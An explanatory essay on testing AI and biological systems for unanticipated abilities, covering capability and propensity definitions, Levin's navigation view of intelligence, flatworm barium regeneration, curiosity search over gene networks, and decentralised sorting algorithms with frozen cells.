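# Testing AI Systems for Abilities Their Designers Did Not Anticipate

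## Why builders may not know what a system can do

Testing an AI system for unanticipated abilities means looking for things it can do that its designers neither planned nor predicted. Most evaluations use benchmarks, in which someone decides which tasks a system ought to face, sets a scoring rule for each and counts the successes. Benchmarks work well for questions the tester already has, such as how many items of a law exam a chatbot gets right. Biologists, psychologists and some AI researchers have done a smaller body of work without a preset list of tasks. They put a system in a controlled situation, vary the situation, and infer the system's abilities from what it does. This kind of experiment is called a behavioural assay, and its subject can be an animal, a clump of cells, a short sorting program or a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue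 a text).

The difference between a benchmark and an assay matters because one success has many possible causes. Voudouris, writing for a Cambridge research programme that studies AI with the methods of cognitive psychology, retells a story from 1892 about a cat that opened a door. She jumped at the handle, hung from it by one paw, pressed the latch with the other and pushed at the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood the latch, copied people, or found the movement by trial and error. A benchmark consisting of this one door would give her full marks in every case, whereas an assay would test her again with the door changed. She should manage a slightly different door if she understands latches, but probably not if she learned one movement by rote. If she had tied the movement to the door's colour, repainting the door would be enough to make her fail.

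Researchers have tested language models in the same way. In an experiment that Voudouris describes, several models were given a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and correctly inferred that someone who had read only the label would expect chocolate. Other experimenters then made the bag transparent, and models still answered chocolate, even though the person could now see the popcorn. Those were early models, and current ones may well pass, but a pass on the altered story would again have more than one explanation, so the tester would have to change something else. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue more generally that evaluators should observe, perturb and interpret what AI agents do, because a score for the outcome doesn't show the process behind it.

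### The basic terms

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in scare quotes and do not assume that a model wants anything. They use "model" to mean only the mathematical function at the system's core. The code that cuts text into pieces, the rule for picking the next word, the hidden instructions and the content filters are background conditions. A claim that a model can do something therefore means that it can do it under particular conditions, and somebody who finds better conditions may show that the builder ruled out an ability too soon.

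*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a more statistical definition. A capability is present if the average score over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$ stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \geq \tau$$

where $m$ is the score, and small changes of wording must not destroy the result. This suits an ability that a model shows dependably. Averaged over ordinary prompts, though, an ability that only an odd prompt brings out would vanish. The same paper has a word for abilities that prompting or steering can bring out, "latent", as against "absent" ones, which a model acquires only through further training. Anyone searching for unexpected abilities is mostly after the latent ones. A capability, then, is something that a tester can bring a system to do under some stated conditions.

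A tendency, often called a "propensity" in the technical literature, is what a system does when nothing requires it to do one thing rather than another. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that favours red things and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot holds 101, even a slight liking for red makes the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars, only a strong liking does.

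The two notions also call for different mathematics. In a standard model of testing, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For tendencies Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves,

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

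which gives a hill: success is likely between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and falls off on both sides, as it does for an investor who is either reckless or too timid to invest. They tried this on four tendencies in six families of language models, and predicted behaviour better from capabilities and tendencies together than from either alone. They had pushed the models up and down each scale first, so the result supports the measuring method more than any claim about how the models behave when left alone.

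A problem space is a set of possible states, the moves between them, and some states that count as goals. In a city, the states could be street corners, connected by streets, with the railway station as the goal. Navigation is reaching the goal from varied starting points, which someone who has memorised a single sequence of turns cannot do. A perturbation is a change the tester makes, such as closing a street, to see whether the traveller still arrives. The states don't have to be physical, and could be positions in a card game or drafts of a proof. A sandbox is an environment cut off from real systems, where a tester can record every action and no action does harm.

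### Who is ignorant of what

People who speak of testing for the unexpected often run together three situations.

Some tests put a system in a space that is new to it but known to the tester. In a maze, for example, the tester knows the way out and can write the scoring rule in advance. Virtual arenas modelled on animal experiments and game worlds whose rules the player has to discover are also tests of this kind. They can surprise a builder with how well or badly a system does, but they are less likely to reveal an ability that nobody had a name for.

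In other cases, the tester lacks knowledge. The system may work well in its own space and have an ability that nobody has thought to look for. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, suggests in *Bioelectric networks* that if people had a tongue that faced inwards and tasted their own blood, they would notice all the clever things their liver and kidneys do. He says that rating the intelligence of another system is a test of the rater. A scoring rule written in advance doesn't help, because testers can't score an ability they haven't thought of. They can widen the search by having one model write tests for another, as in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), by leaving agents without a task and reading the record, or by following up on accidents.

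The hardest case is when a system faces a space it has no history with and the tester does not know which ability would help there. The usual biological example is flatworms that regrow their heads in a poison not found in their habitat, and a computational one is arrays of numbers that sort themselves around damaged members. The tester has to disturb the system, record more than seems relevant, and examine the records afterwards. Any ability the tester seems to find is still a guess, and needs a new experiment with a known space and a scoring rule.

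"Unintended" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that training did not aim at the ability, as when an early language model that had learned only to predict the next word could also add two-digit numbers. It can mean that no line of the algorithm specifies the behaviour. This sense is informative for a hand-written program but much less so for a neural network, whose code specifies hardly any behaviour. It can also mean that the designer does not want the behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that assigns staff to tasks very ably but also favours a certain gender or age. Its owners would object to this bias even if the system had learned it faithfully from its training data. A behaviour can be unintended in one sense but not another, since a designer may welcome an ability that nobody trained for. All three senses also differ from "unanticipated", which concerns only what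 the designer knew; a designer may fully expect behaviour that she dislikes.

### The argument for open-ended tests

The case for looking beyond the builder's list runs roughly as follows.

1. Knowing a system's parts, or the objective that guided its training, does not by itself give its behaviour in every environment.
2. Its behaviour in a new environment is therefore an empirical matter.
3. Builders form their expectations from what they know of the parts, the objective and the environments they have already tried.
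4. So tests that stay inside those expectations can miss things, and testers should not confine themselves to them.

The popcorn story illustrates the opening premise. A model that tracks what a person can see and a model that repeats the bag's label give the same answer when the bag is opaque, so a training objective that rewards right answers about opaque bags cannot distinguish them. The step from this premise to the conclusion needs more support than it usually gets. Even if behaviour can only be discovered by testing, the untested part may contain nothing worth finding. The argument also provides no way to choose which of the endless possible environments to try. It justifies some open-ended testing, but how much depends on what such tests have found so far.

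A programmer may object to the second premise because a program's code, input and random-number seed together determine its output. Anyone who has all three can in principle predict that output, which seems to leave no empirical question.

Predicting what a program will do may require running it. Some programs have a shortcut. For example, the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can replace a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100, giving 5,050 directly. Many programs have no known shortcut, and a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 rules out a universal one, because no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. One can always simulate a finite run step by step, but that amounts to running the program.

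A programmer can prove some properties of a program, such as that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list, and testing would add nothing to the proof. But the proof covers only the property someone thought to state, under the conditions they assumed, and questions about other properties remain open. The behavior of an agent that deals with people or works on the open web also depends on its surroundings, for which nobody has the source code.

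Levin applies the argument much more broadly in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, which treats today's AI as one small region in a space of possible beings that also includes cells, embryos, cyborgs and hybrids of tissue and machine. He calls the study of all of them "diverse intelligence". He thinks people can no longer reliably judge an unfamiliar thing by what it is made of or where it came from, as they used to. In his view, words like "machine" or "learning agent" describe the tools an observer plans to use on a system, and only experiments can show which tools work. He argues that an algorithm does not fully describe a machine, just as the laws of chemistry do not fully describe a human mind.

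Levin's last comparison is about inner life, but someone who thinks language models have none can still accept all four steps of the argument for testing above. He also says it is too early to place any given AI on his spectrum, so the essay gives a reason to run experiments but does not predict what they will find.

### Intelligence as navigation

Testers who look for abilities where nobody expected them need a way to recognise them. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, suggest that intelligence is competence at navigating any space, meaning any collection of states with some notion of distance between them. Examples include streets, the possible patterns of gene activity in a cell, and the possible shapes of a body. People readily spot intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speed through three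 dimensions, and the proposal is meant to help them recognise it elsewhere.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) attributes to the psychologist William James the line "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." The paper gives the example of a thirsty person, who opens the fridge, asks a waiter or drinks from a river, and on a desert island may light a fire to attract a ship. Evaluators can turn this criterion directly into a test by keeping the goal, removing the usual means, and checking whether the system still reaches the goal.

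Competence comes in degrees. A marble in a smooth bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point, but one dent in the side is enough to stop it. Fields and Levin suggest that the capacity to cross a space without getting stuck in such dents, called local optima, could be developed into a formal measure of IQ for that space. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* shows a dog that sees its goal on the far side of a fence and has to walk away from the goal to get around. An experimenter can measure, at least in part, how far a system will move away from its goal in order to reach it later.

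Fields and Levin also have a theory of where spaces come from. In their theory, a system learns about its environment and acts on it only through a boundary, and it keeps itself going by predicting what will happen at that boundary and acting to reduce the errors. It cannot model every variable there, so it models groups of variables that change together, such as the apparent positions of objects when an animal moves. Each group amounts to a space. Random movement helps the system find these spaces, and their example is infants' babbling. A tester can use the navigation criterion without accepting any of this, and an experiment that shows a system getting round a barrier does not confirm the theory.

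In January 2026, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues extended the proposal in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*. They argue that navigating a problem space is only half of cognition, because a system that learns also remaps the space. They define remapping as working new information from experience into the internal representation that makes up the problem space. When an animal enters unfamiliar surroundings, its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and orientation, forms a new spatial representation. In a language model, each word enters as a list of numbers, and successive layers of the network adjust those numbers to fit the surrounding text. Hartl and colleagues count both as remapping, along with the immune system's production of new antibodies.

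This account is so broad that it is hard to say which learning system would *not* remap, and the paper's argument rests on known mechanisms. For testers, it means that if a system changes its map as it goes, its tenth trial in an arena is not a repeat of its first, and the space the tester recorded may not be the one the system is using. The three papers on navigation share Levin as an author, so their agreement is not independent support. His laboratory also has a sponsored research agreement with a company that works on bio-inspired AI, according to the disclosure in the paper with Pezzulo.

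The proposal leaves open who chooses the space and the goal. Fields and Levin say that observers define problem spaces, that several observers may define different and equally useful ones, and that no experiment from outside can determine which spaces a system itself operates in. They treat claims about goals as engineering claims, which are good to the extent that they help someone predict and control the system. That standard is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the tester's restraint. A tester who picks the goal after seeing where a system ended up can describe even a falling stone as a competent navigator. Fixing the goal in advance is not enough, because the tester also chooses how to measure the distance to it. If the tester uses straight-line distance, the dog at the fence walks away from its goal and shows something like foresight, but along the path it has to walk, it gets closer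 with every step.

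## Navigation by cells and gene networks

Biologists who speak of navigation in non-physical spaces rely on experiments in which they damage or poison an animal and record how its cells recover.

### Flatworms in barium

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms that can regrow almost any part of the body. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues put *Dugesia japonica* worms in a weak solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores through which potassium ions enter and leave a cell, which upsets the cell's electrical state. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads within 72 hours, back to a sharp line at the eyes. The worms stayed in the barium, and after about 15 days a bud of new tissue appeared. By day 37 they had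 heads of normal shape that tolerated barium. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost this tolerance, and they lost their heads again within 24 hours of returning to barium.

The experimenters sequenced RNA from the tolerant heads to see which genes had become more or less active. About 2,700 of 138,026 coding sequences, or 1.98%, differed by more than a factor of two. The heads had begun to make an ion channel called TRPMα and made much less of several innexins, proteins that form junctions between neighbouring cells. Worms given a drug that blocks TRPM channels lost their tolerance, so TRPMα probably contributes to it.

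Levin and his colleagues find this remarkable because they think planarians rarely if ever encountered barium as they evolved. If so, natural selection cannot have given them a response specific to barium, and the cells must have found a few useful changes among an astronomical number of possible ones. But the worms' ancestors must often have had to restore their ion balance after other disturbances, and a general response to those might also work against barium, without any search.

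Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment on single worms, since the earlier study had pooled them. After 23 days they sequenced 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six that had grown from tail pieces in plain water. The tail pieces, a control that the 2019 study lacked, also had to build a head, but without barium. They differed from the intact worms in the expression of 1,853 genes. The barium worms differed from the intact worms in only 132, 42 of which also differed in the tail pieces. Oddly, the barium worms had new heads but showed few of the usual signs of regeneration. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that these worms skipped genes that a head doesn't strictly need, or switched them on at a time that wasn't sampled.

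Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two had a different one, but two worms are too few to establish a second way of adapting to barium. Worms that regrew their heads in groups of 30 differed consistently from isolated worms in only two transcripts.

So the worms seem to converge on one solution, or perhaps two. They would do that if they were good navigators with a common goal, but also if they shared a built-in stress response. Some worms died, and the experimenters sequenced only those that had fully recovered. Sequencing destroys the worm, so nobody has followed one along its path through the space of gene activity, and the "search" is inferred from where the survivors started and ended up.

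In anatomy, an experimenter can watch the path each organ takes. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial organs developed in the wrong places after experimenters interfered with the embryos. As these tadpoles turned into frogs, the organs moved along unusual routes, sometimes overshot and came back, and mostly ended up in a normal frog face. A programme that moved every organ a fixed distance in a fixed direction would have left the face scrambled.

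The end state can change as well as the route. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, experimenters beheaded flatworms of the species *Girardia dorotocephala* and briefly blocked the junctions between their cells. Some worms grew heads shaped like those of three other species, although their genes were unchanged. A tester therefore can't infer the goal from the genome alone.

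### Measuring a search against chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number for how well a system searches. Their description of a problem space adds three things to the states and the moves: the moves that physics rules out, a score for how good each state is, and the number of steps that the system can look ahead. Each move also has a cost, such as time or energy. They define search efficiency as

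$$K = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right),$$

where $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the expected cost of reaching a goal state by random moves and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected cost for the system under study. A system no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means a tenfold saving. Both costs must refer to the same problem space, with the same permitted moves.

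Their simpler example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food a tenth of a millimetre away in about 100 seconds. Other researchers have measured how fast amoebae spread out when they wander at random. At that rate, a random walk would take about 17,500 seconds to cover the same distance, so $K$ is about 2.2. A different textbook formula for the random walk halves that time, which lowers $K$ by only 0.3.

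For the barium worms, Chis-Ciure and Levin have to imagine the blind search. Their estimate goes as follows.

1. Suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 genes that responded to barium. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. A beheaded worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each divides about once every 30 hours. Let every cell try one new combination per division.
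3. The cells then need $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ rounds to try everything, which takes about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds, or $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years.
4. The worms took 37 days, or about $3.2 \times 10^{6}$ seconds.
5. The ratio is about $2 \times 10^{21}$, so $K$ is about 21.

They call this conservative, since it considers only genes observed to respond and lets all the stem cells search in parallel. But no experiment supports the figure of ten genes, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The table varies two of the assumptions and keeps the rest, using the 132 genes from Kapsetaki and colleagues as the alternative pool.

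| Genes to choose from | Genes that must change | Time for blind search | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years | 21 |
| 2,700 | 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2,700 | 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 132 | 10 | 11 million years | 8.0 |
| 132 | 3 | 5 days | −0.9 |

The two pools aren't strictly comparable, because the smaller one comes from whole worms and the larger one from heads. Still, the same animal's 37-day recovery can look highly intelligent or worse than chance, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

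The blind search also has to find all ten changes at once, and only one combination counts as success. Suppose instead that each change helps a little by itself. In one 30-hour round, 100,000 cells could try every single-gene change about 37 times. If the worm could somehow keep the best change after each round, it would have all ten in under two weeks. This is one of the simplest forms of trial and error, and it would be faster than the real worm.

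Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that $K$ is "only as good as the null model", and they see it as a virtue that the formula makes researchers state their assumptions. That seems fair. The amoeba's score is meaningful because amoebae do move in random walks, but the worm's score of 21 mostly reflects the number of ways to choose ten things from 2,700.

### Gene networks as travellers

In a computer model, a tester can record every step of the path and rerun it as often as needed. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues took 30 published models of biochemical networks from a public database for *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025). They call all 30 gene regulatory networks, although some describe interacting proteins or metabolism. Each model is a set of differential equations that describe how fast the amount of each molecule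 changes, given the amounts of the others.

The list of all these amounts is a point in a space with one dimension per molecule. As the simulation runs, the point traces a path and usually comes to rest. Etcheverry and colleagues treat the network as an agent, the path as its journey, and the resting point as its goal. They define a goal as a steady state that the system "expends effort to reach despite interventions or barriers", and they say explicitly that they don't mean a purpose. To keep the analysis manageable, they look at the final amounts of just two molecules at a time, so every run ends at a point on a plane. They tested 432 systems, each a different pair of molecules from one of the 30 models. They changed only the starting amounts, not the networks' connections.

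Trying random starting amounts can be an inefficient way to find out where a network can end up, because very different starts often lead to the same resting point. Etcheverry and colleagues instead adapted a method from robotics called curiosity search. After an initial batch of random runs, a program repeats five steps.

1. It chooses a target at random on the plane of endpoints, from a rectangle somewhat larger than the area that earlier runs have reached.
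2. It finds the past run whose endpoint came closest to the target.
3. It takes that run's starting amounts and alters them by small random steps.
4. It runs the network from the new start.
5. It stores the start, the path and the endpoint, whether or not the run came near the target.

Many targets will be out of reach, but this doesn't matter because a target beyond the known area still draws the search towards that area's edge. The "curiosity" belongs to the search program, since the network has no access to the target. The program's target also differs from the network's own "goal", which is the point where the network settles.

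To compare the two methods, Etcheverry and colleagues drew a small disc around each endpoint and measured the total area the discs covered. On average, curiosity search covered significantly more area in 290 runs than random search did in 900. In a ten-molecule model of a signalling pathway involving the proteins RKIP and ERK, curiosity search found four clusters of endpoints, while random search found two. The two methods did equally well on some systems, where random search was already efficient.

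The largest gap came in a design problem, which was to find settings that make an artificial three-gene circuit oscillate. This time the program could also change the circuit's connections. In 5,000 trials, curiosity search found 1,167 oscillating circuits and random search found 42. An evolutionary algorithm found one, and gradient descent, which improves a single design by small steps, found none. Those two methods searched for one particular oscillation and got stuck, whereas curiosity search looked only for a different result each time.

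Etcheverry and colleagues also conclude that most of the networks can reach a surprisingly wide range of steady states. Their selection of networks weakens this conclusion, because they had already excluded every system that reached fewer than four distinct endpoints from 50 random starts. For comparison, they generated 300 random networks of similar size and connectivity, none of which would have passed this filter, and used the most varied ones. These covered an area below 0.026, while the biological networks averaged between 0.12 and 0.24, depending on the group of organisms. Part of the difference may come from the filter, and part from the random networks' equations, which all had one simple form.

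Some of the variety may have a less interesting cause. Many models of signalling pathways only convert molecules from one form to another, so the total amount stays constant. A model of this kind that starts with twice as much protein will therefore settle in a different state.

### Noise, pushes and walls

A network that reaches many endpoints may still be easy to knock off course. Biologists test homing animals by carrying them somewhere else or putting obstacles in their way, and Etcheverry and colleagues disturbed their networks in similar ways. They added random noise to the molecule amounts at regular intervals, pushed the network suddenly to another point in the space, or placed barriers across its undisturbed path. They scaled the noise and the pushes to the length of the original path. For each system, they took a tenth of the runs found by curiosity search, chosen to cover the reachable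 area well, and repeated each run three times under each of 18 kinds of disturbance. They scored each repeat by the distance between the old and new endpoints, as a share of the original path's extent.

The median shift was reportedly relatively low, with large differences between systems. One network followed a path with several loops and detours and returned to it after almost every push. Another did nearly as well against walls, while a third got stuck behind them or wandered off. In the RKIP–ERK model, a push usually moved the network onto a path parallel to the old one, which led to a different endpoint. That would fit the bathwater explanation, since a push that adds molecules also changes the total.

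Etcheverry and colleagues also used this model to illustrate a medical application. High ERK with low RKIP often goes with tumours, so they labelled that region of the plane "disease" and another region "healthy". Six of the ten most robust endpoints lay in the disease region. They then looked for a treatment that sets the level of one other molecule every ten seconds for 100 seconds. Random search was enough to find one that moved all six states to the healthy region, even with noise, pushes and walls.

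In comments published by eLife, one reviewer of the study by Etcheverry and colleagues objected that beating random search does little to show whether the method finds the true steady states. Etcheverry and colleagues responded by running curiosity search on two small models whose steady states were already known, one with a single state and one with a healthy and a diabetic state, and it found them all. They conceded that random search would usually succeed on models this simple. Nobody has a complete list of steady states for the complicated models, so the method may have missed some.

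The other reviewer considered the evidence for the search and the perturbation tests solid, but the evidence for the applications incomplete. The reviewer doubted that the treatment example needed the catalogue of endpoints. Etcheverry and colleagues explained in their reply to the first round of reviews that they had learned from the catalogue which disease states a treatment would have to reverse. The reviewer also warned against comparing groups of organisms when the plants and the slime moulds had only one network each.

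### Goals or stable states

A sceptic can describe all of these results without mentioning goals. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A network returns after a push if it is still in the basin, and otherwise ends up elsewhere. The glossary of Etcheverry and colleagues pairs the two vocabularies term by term, matching "robust goal" with "robust attractor". By that standard, a marble in a bowl has a robust goal. The definition also mentions effort, but the tests do not measure it.

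For a simulated network, the sceptic seems to be right. The equations, starting amounts and disturbance determine each run, so no run could show that the network has a goal rather than an attractor. The navigation reading can still help a tester decide what to try. Etcheverry and colleagues say that studies of robustness in biology usually alter the network or choose disturbances without first observing its behaviour. They say they thought of putting walls in a network's way because ethologists had done so with ants, though someone thinking about basins of attraction could have had the same idea.

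The argument is harder to settle for living animals, because nobody has the equations. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss several critics, including the philosopher Fred Adams, who thinks that people who attribute memory or decisions to cells are using those words too loosely. In his view, real cognition requires representations, which are internal states that stand for something and can be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite a review by Loy and colleagues, who found that some reports of associative learning in single cells had failed to replicate.

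Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with another planarian experiment. Researchers used a drug to alter the pattern of voltages across a worm's body. The worm looked normal and kept its one head, but when the researchers cut it, the middle piece grew two. Its descendants went on growing two heads after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the voltage pattern represents the body to be built after an injury, not the current body. The goal reading does make a definite prediction here. If cells build towards a stored target, rewriting the target should change what they build later, even if the genes and present anatomy are left alone. A sceptic can reply that an electrical circuit with two stable states would behave the same way, and that seems right too. The two sides agree about what the worm will do but disagree about whether "target" is a good name for one of the circuit's states.

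Chis-Ciure and Levin, too, judge such words by their usefulness, which the RKIP–ERK treatment could help test. In real cells, the short treatment should leave the pathway in the healthy region after the drug is gone, and the cells should return there when disturbed. The attractor reading predicts the same results, but success would at least show that testing networks the way researchers test animals can find useful treatments.

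An experimenter could run a sharper test by sequencing different barium worms every day or two during the weeks of recovery. If the cells are searching, the genes that change should differ widely between worms in the early days, and some of those changes should later disappear. If the cells have a general stress response, the same genes should change in the same order in nearly every worm.

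## Sorting algorithms tested as if they were organisms

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, the programs computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. These algorithms have no undiscovered parts. Programmers have studied them for decades, the code takes a few lines, and a tester can record every step. By contrast, a biologist who watches a worm recover from poison can't exclude a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet.

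Morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape, partly involves putting things in the right order. A tadpole, for example, needs its organs in a fixed sequence from front to back. In this model, the tadpoles with scrambled faces that mostly turned into normal frogs correspond to a shuffled list that ends up sorted. The analogy is thin, because real cells also divide, die and change type. But the experiment also tests whether even a sorting program can do things that aren't specified in its code. If it can, programmers have less reason to be sure what a more complicated program will do.

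### Removing the controller

A conventional sorting program has a single controller that has access to the whole list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues rewrote three standard sorting algorithms to work without one. Each number, which they call a cell, runs its own copy of a sorting rule, and all the cells run at the same time.

| Algorithm | With a controller | With each cell acting for itself |
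|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | The controller goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. | A cell swaps with its left neighbour if that one is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. |
| Insertion sort | The controller takes the next unsorted number and moves it left to its place among the sorted ones. | A cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once all the cells to its left are in order. |
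| Selection sort | The controller finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next free place. | A cell has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that one is larger. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right. |

Their other change was to allow damage. The usual textbook assumption is that every move in a sorting program succeeds. Zhang and colleagues froze one, two or three cells in one of two ways. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can still swap with it. An immovable frozen cell cannot be moved at all.

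Without damage, all three cell-level versions sorted their lists completely. Bubble sort and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as the conventional versions, which use a controller, and selection sort needed 11 times as many. If looking at a number also counts as a step, because sensing takes effort for an animal, the conventional bubble and insertion sorts took about 1.5 and 2 times as many steps as the cell-level ones. This is probably because a cell that has reached its place stops comparing itself with others. Cell-level selection sort still took 1.17 times as many steps as the conventional version.

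### What a frozen cell blocks

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* (late 2025), Levin says he tested the sorting algorithms the way he tests everything else, by guessing a system's goal and putting a barrier in its way. The frozen cells are the barriers in this experiment.

Zhang and colleagues counted order violations in the finished lists, the places where a number is smaller than the one just before it. The cell-level versions ended with fewer violations than the conventional ones. With immovable frozen cells, selection sort did best, averaging 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 violations for one, two and three frozen cells. Bubble sort did worst, with 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. The ranking reversed with movable frozen cells, where bubble sort averaged 0, 0.8 and 2.64 violations and selection sort averaged 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24.

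Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as measures of error tolerance. The figures for immovable cells also follow from a short calculation that they don't make. In bubble sort a number can trade places only with its immediate neighbour, so nothing gets past an immovable cell, and the two sides of the list are sorted separately. If $L$ numbers lie to the left of the immovable one, it will be out of order with them unless it is the largest of the $L+1$. The chance of a violation on that side is therefore $L/(L+1)$, and the same holds for the right side. Averaged over all positions in a list of 100, this gives 1.90 violations. The same reasoning gives 3.67 for two immovable cells and 5.35 for three, which is very close to what the experiment found.

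Bubble sort doesn't get round an immovable cell, but selection sort does, because its cells can swap over any distance. The rest of the list then ends up in order around the stuck number, as in 1 2 9 3 4, and each stuck number causes one violation. This agrees with the observed averages of 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. At least for immovable cells, the barrier test mostly measured how far each rule lets a number jump, which the programmers had written into the rules.

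### Moving away from the goal

William James used magnets to illustrate how a system without intelligence behaves. When a piece of wood separates them, they press against it and never go around it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a list being sorted can do better, so they looked for delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less sorted for a while and more sorted afterwards.

Their measure starts from sortedness, the percentage of cells that are in the right order. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they compared the two changes:

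$$DG = \frac{\text{rise in sortedness after the drop}}{\text{drop in sortedness}}.$$

For the cell-level versions of two algorithms, the averages over 100 runs were as follows.

| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Under the formula as written, an average of 0.24 would mean that the lists typically regained a quarter of what they had lost, and such lists could hardly end up sorted. The calculation probably included a step that the formula leaves out, such as subtracting the loss first. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute amounts.

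Selection sort had the highest values overall but showed no clear trend as the number of frozen cells grew. The trend matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, something that moves at random will also step backwards sometimes. They argue that backtracking counts as problem-solving only if it happens more when there are obstacles, and they conclude that bubble and insertion sort meet this criterion.

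It was right to look for a trend in delayed gratification as more cells are frozen, but the trend is small compared with the delayed gratification that occurs when none are. With no frozen cells, bubble sort reaches about two thirds of its highest value, and insertion sort more than nine tenths. Most of the backtracking therefore has nothing to do with barriers. It doesn't depend much on removing the controller either. Conventional insertion sort had almost the same delayed gratification as the cell-level version, conventional selection sort had more, and only conventional bubble sort had less, by 0.16 on average.

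The list 2 4 1 3 shows why this background level exists. The only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1. Bubble sort swaps them, which gives 2 1 4 3. Now two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, because 2 stands before 1 and 4 stands before 3. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues use, the list is further from being sorted than it was before the swap.

Mathematicians also commonly measure disorder by counting inversions, which are pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The paper doesn't use this measure. The list 2 4 1 3 has three inversions: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. The swap puts 4 and 1 in order without changing the order of any other pair, so two inversions remain. By this measure the list is closer to being sorted, and two more swaps will sort it.

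| List | Neighbours in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The same thing happens in a list of any length. Bubble sort and insertion sort only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. When a controller shifts a number several places to the left, it makes several such swaps. No third number lies between two neighbours, so swapping them changes the order of that pair alone and lowers the number of inversions by exactly one. Under this measure, neither algorithm ever backtracks, with or without a controller.

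The number of inversions at the start therefore determines the number of swaps in a complete run. A randomly shuffled list of $n$ different numbers has $n(n-1)/4$ inversions on average, which is 2,475 for 100 numbers. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 2,449 swaps for cell-level bubble sort, 2,483 for insertion sort, and 2,476 when they mixed the two. The small differences come from random variation in the shuffles. No method that swaps only neighbours could have sorted these lists in fewer swaps. The list seems to move away from sorted order under only one of the two measures.

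Frozen cells prevent some swaps, but each swap that does happen still removes an inversion. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 therefore can't mean that bubble sort backtracks more, as measured by inversions, when it meets a barrier. It may mean that frozen cells change the order of the other swaps, which changes the pattern of violations between neighbours.

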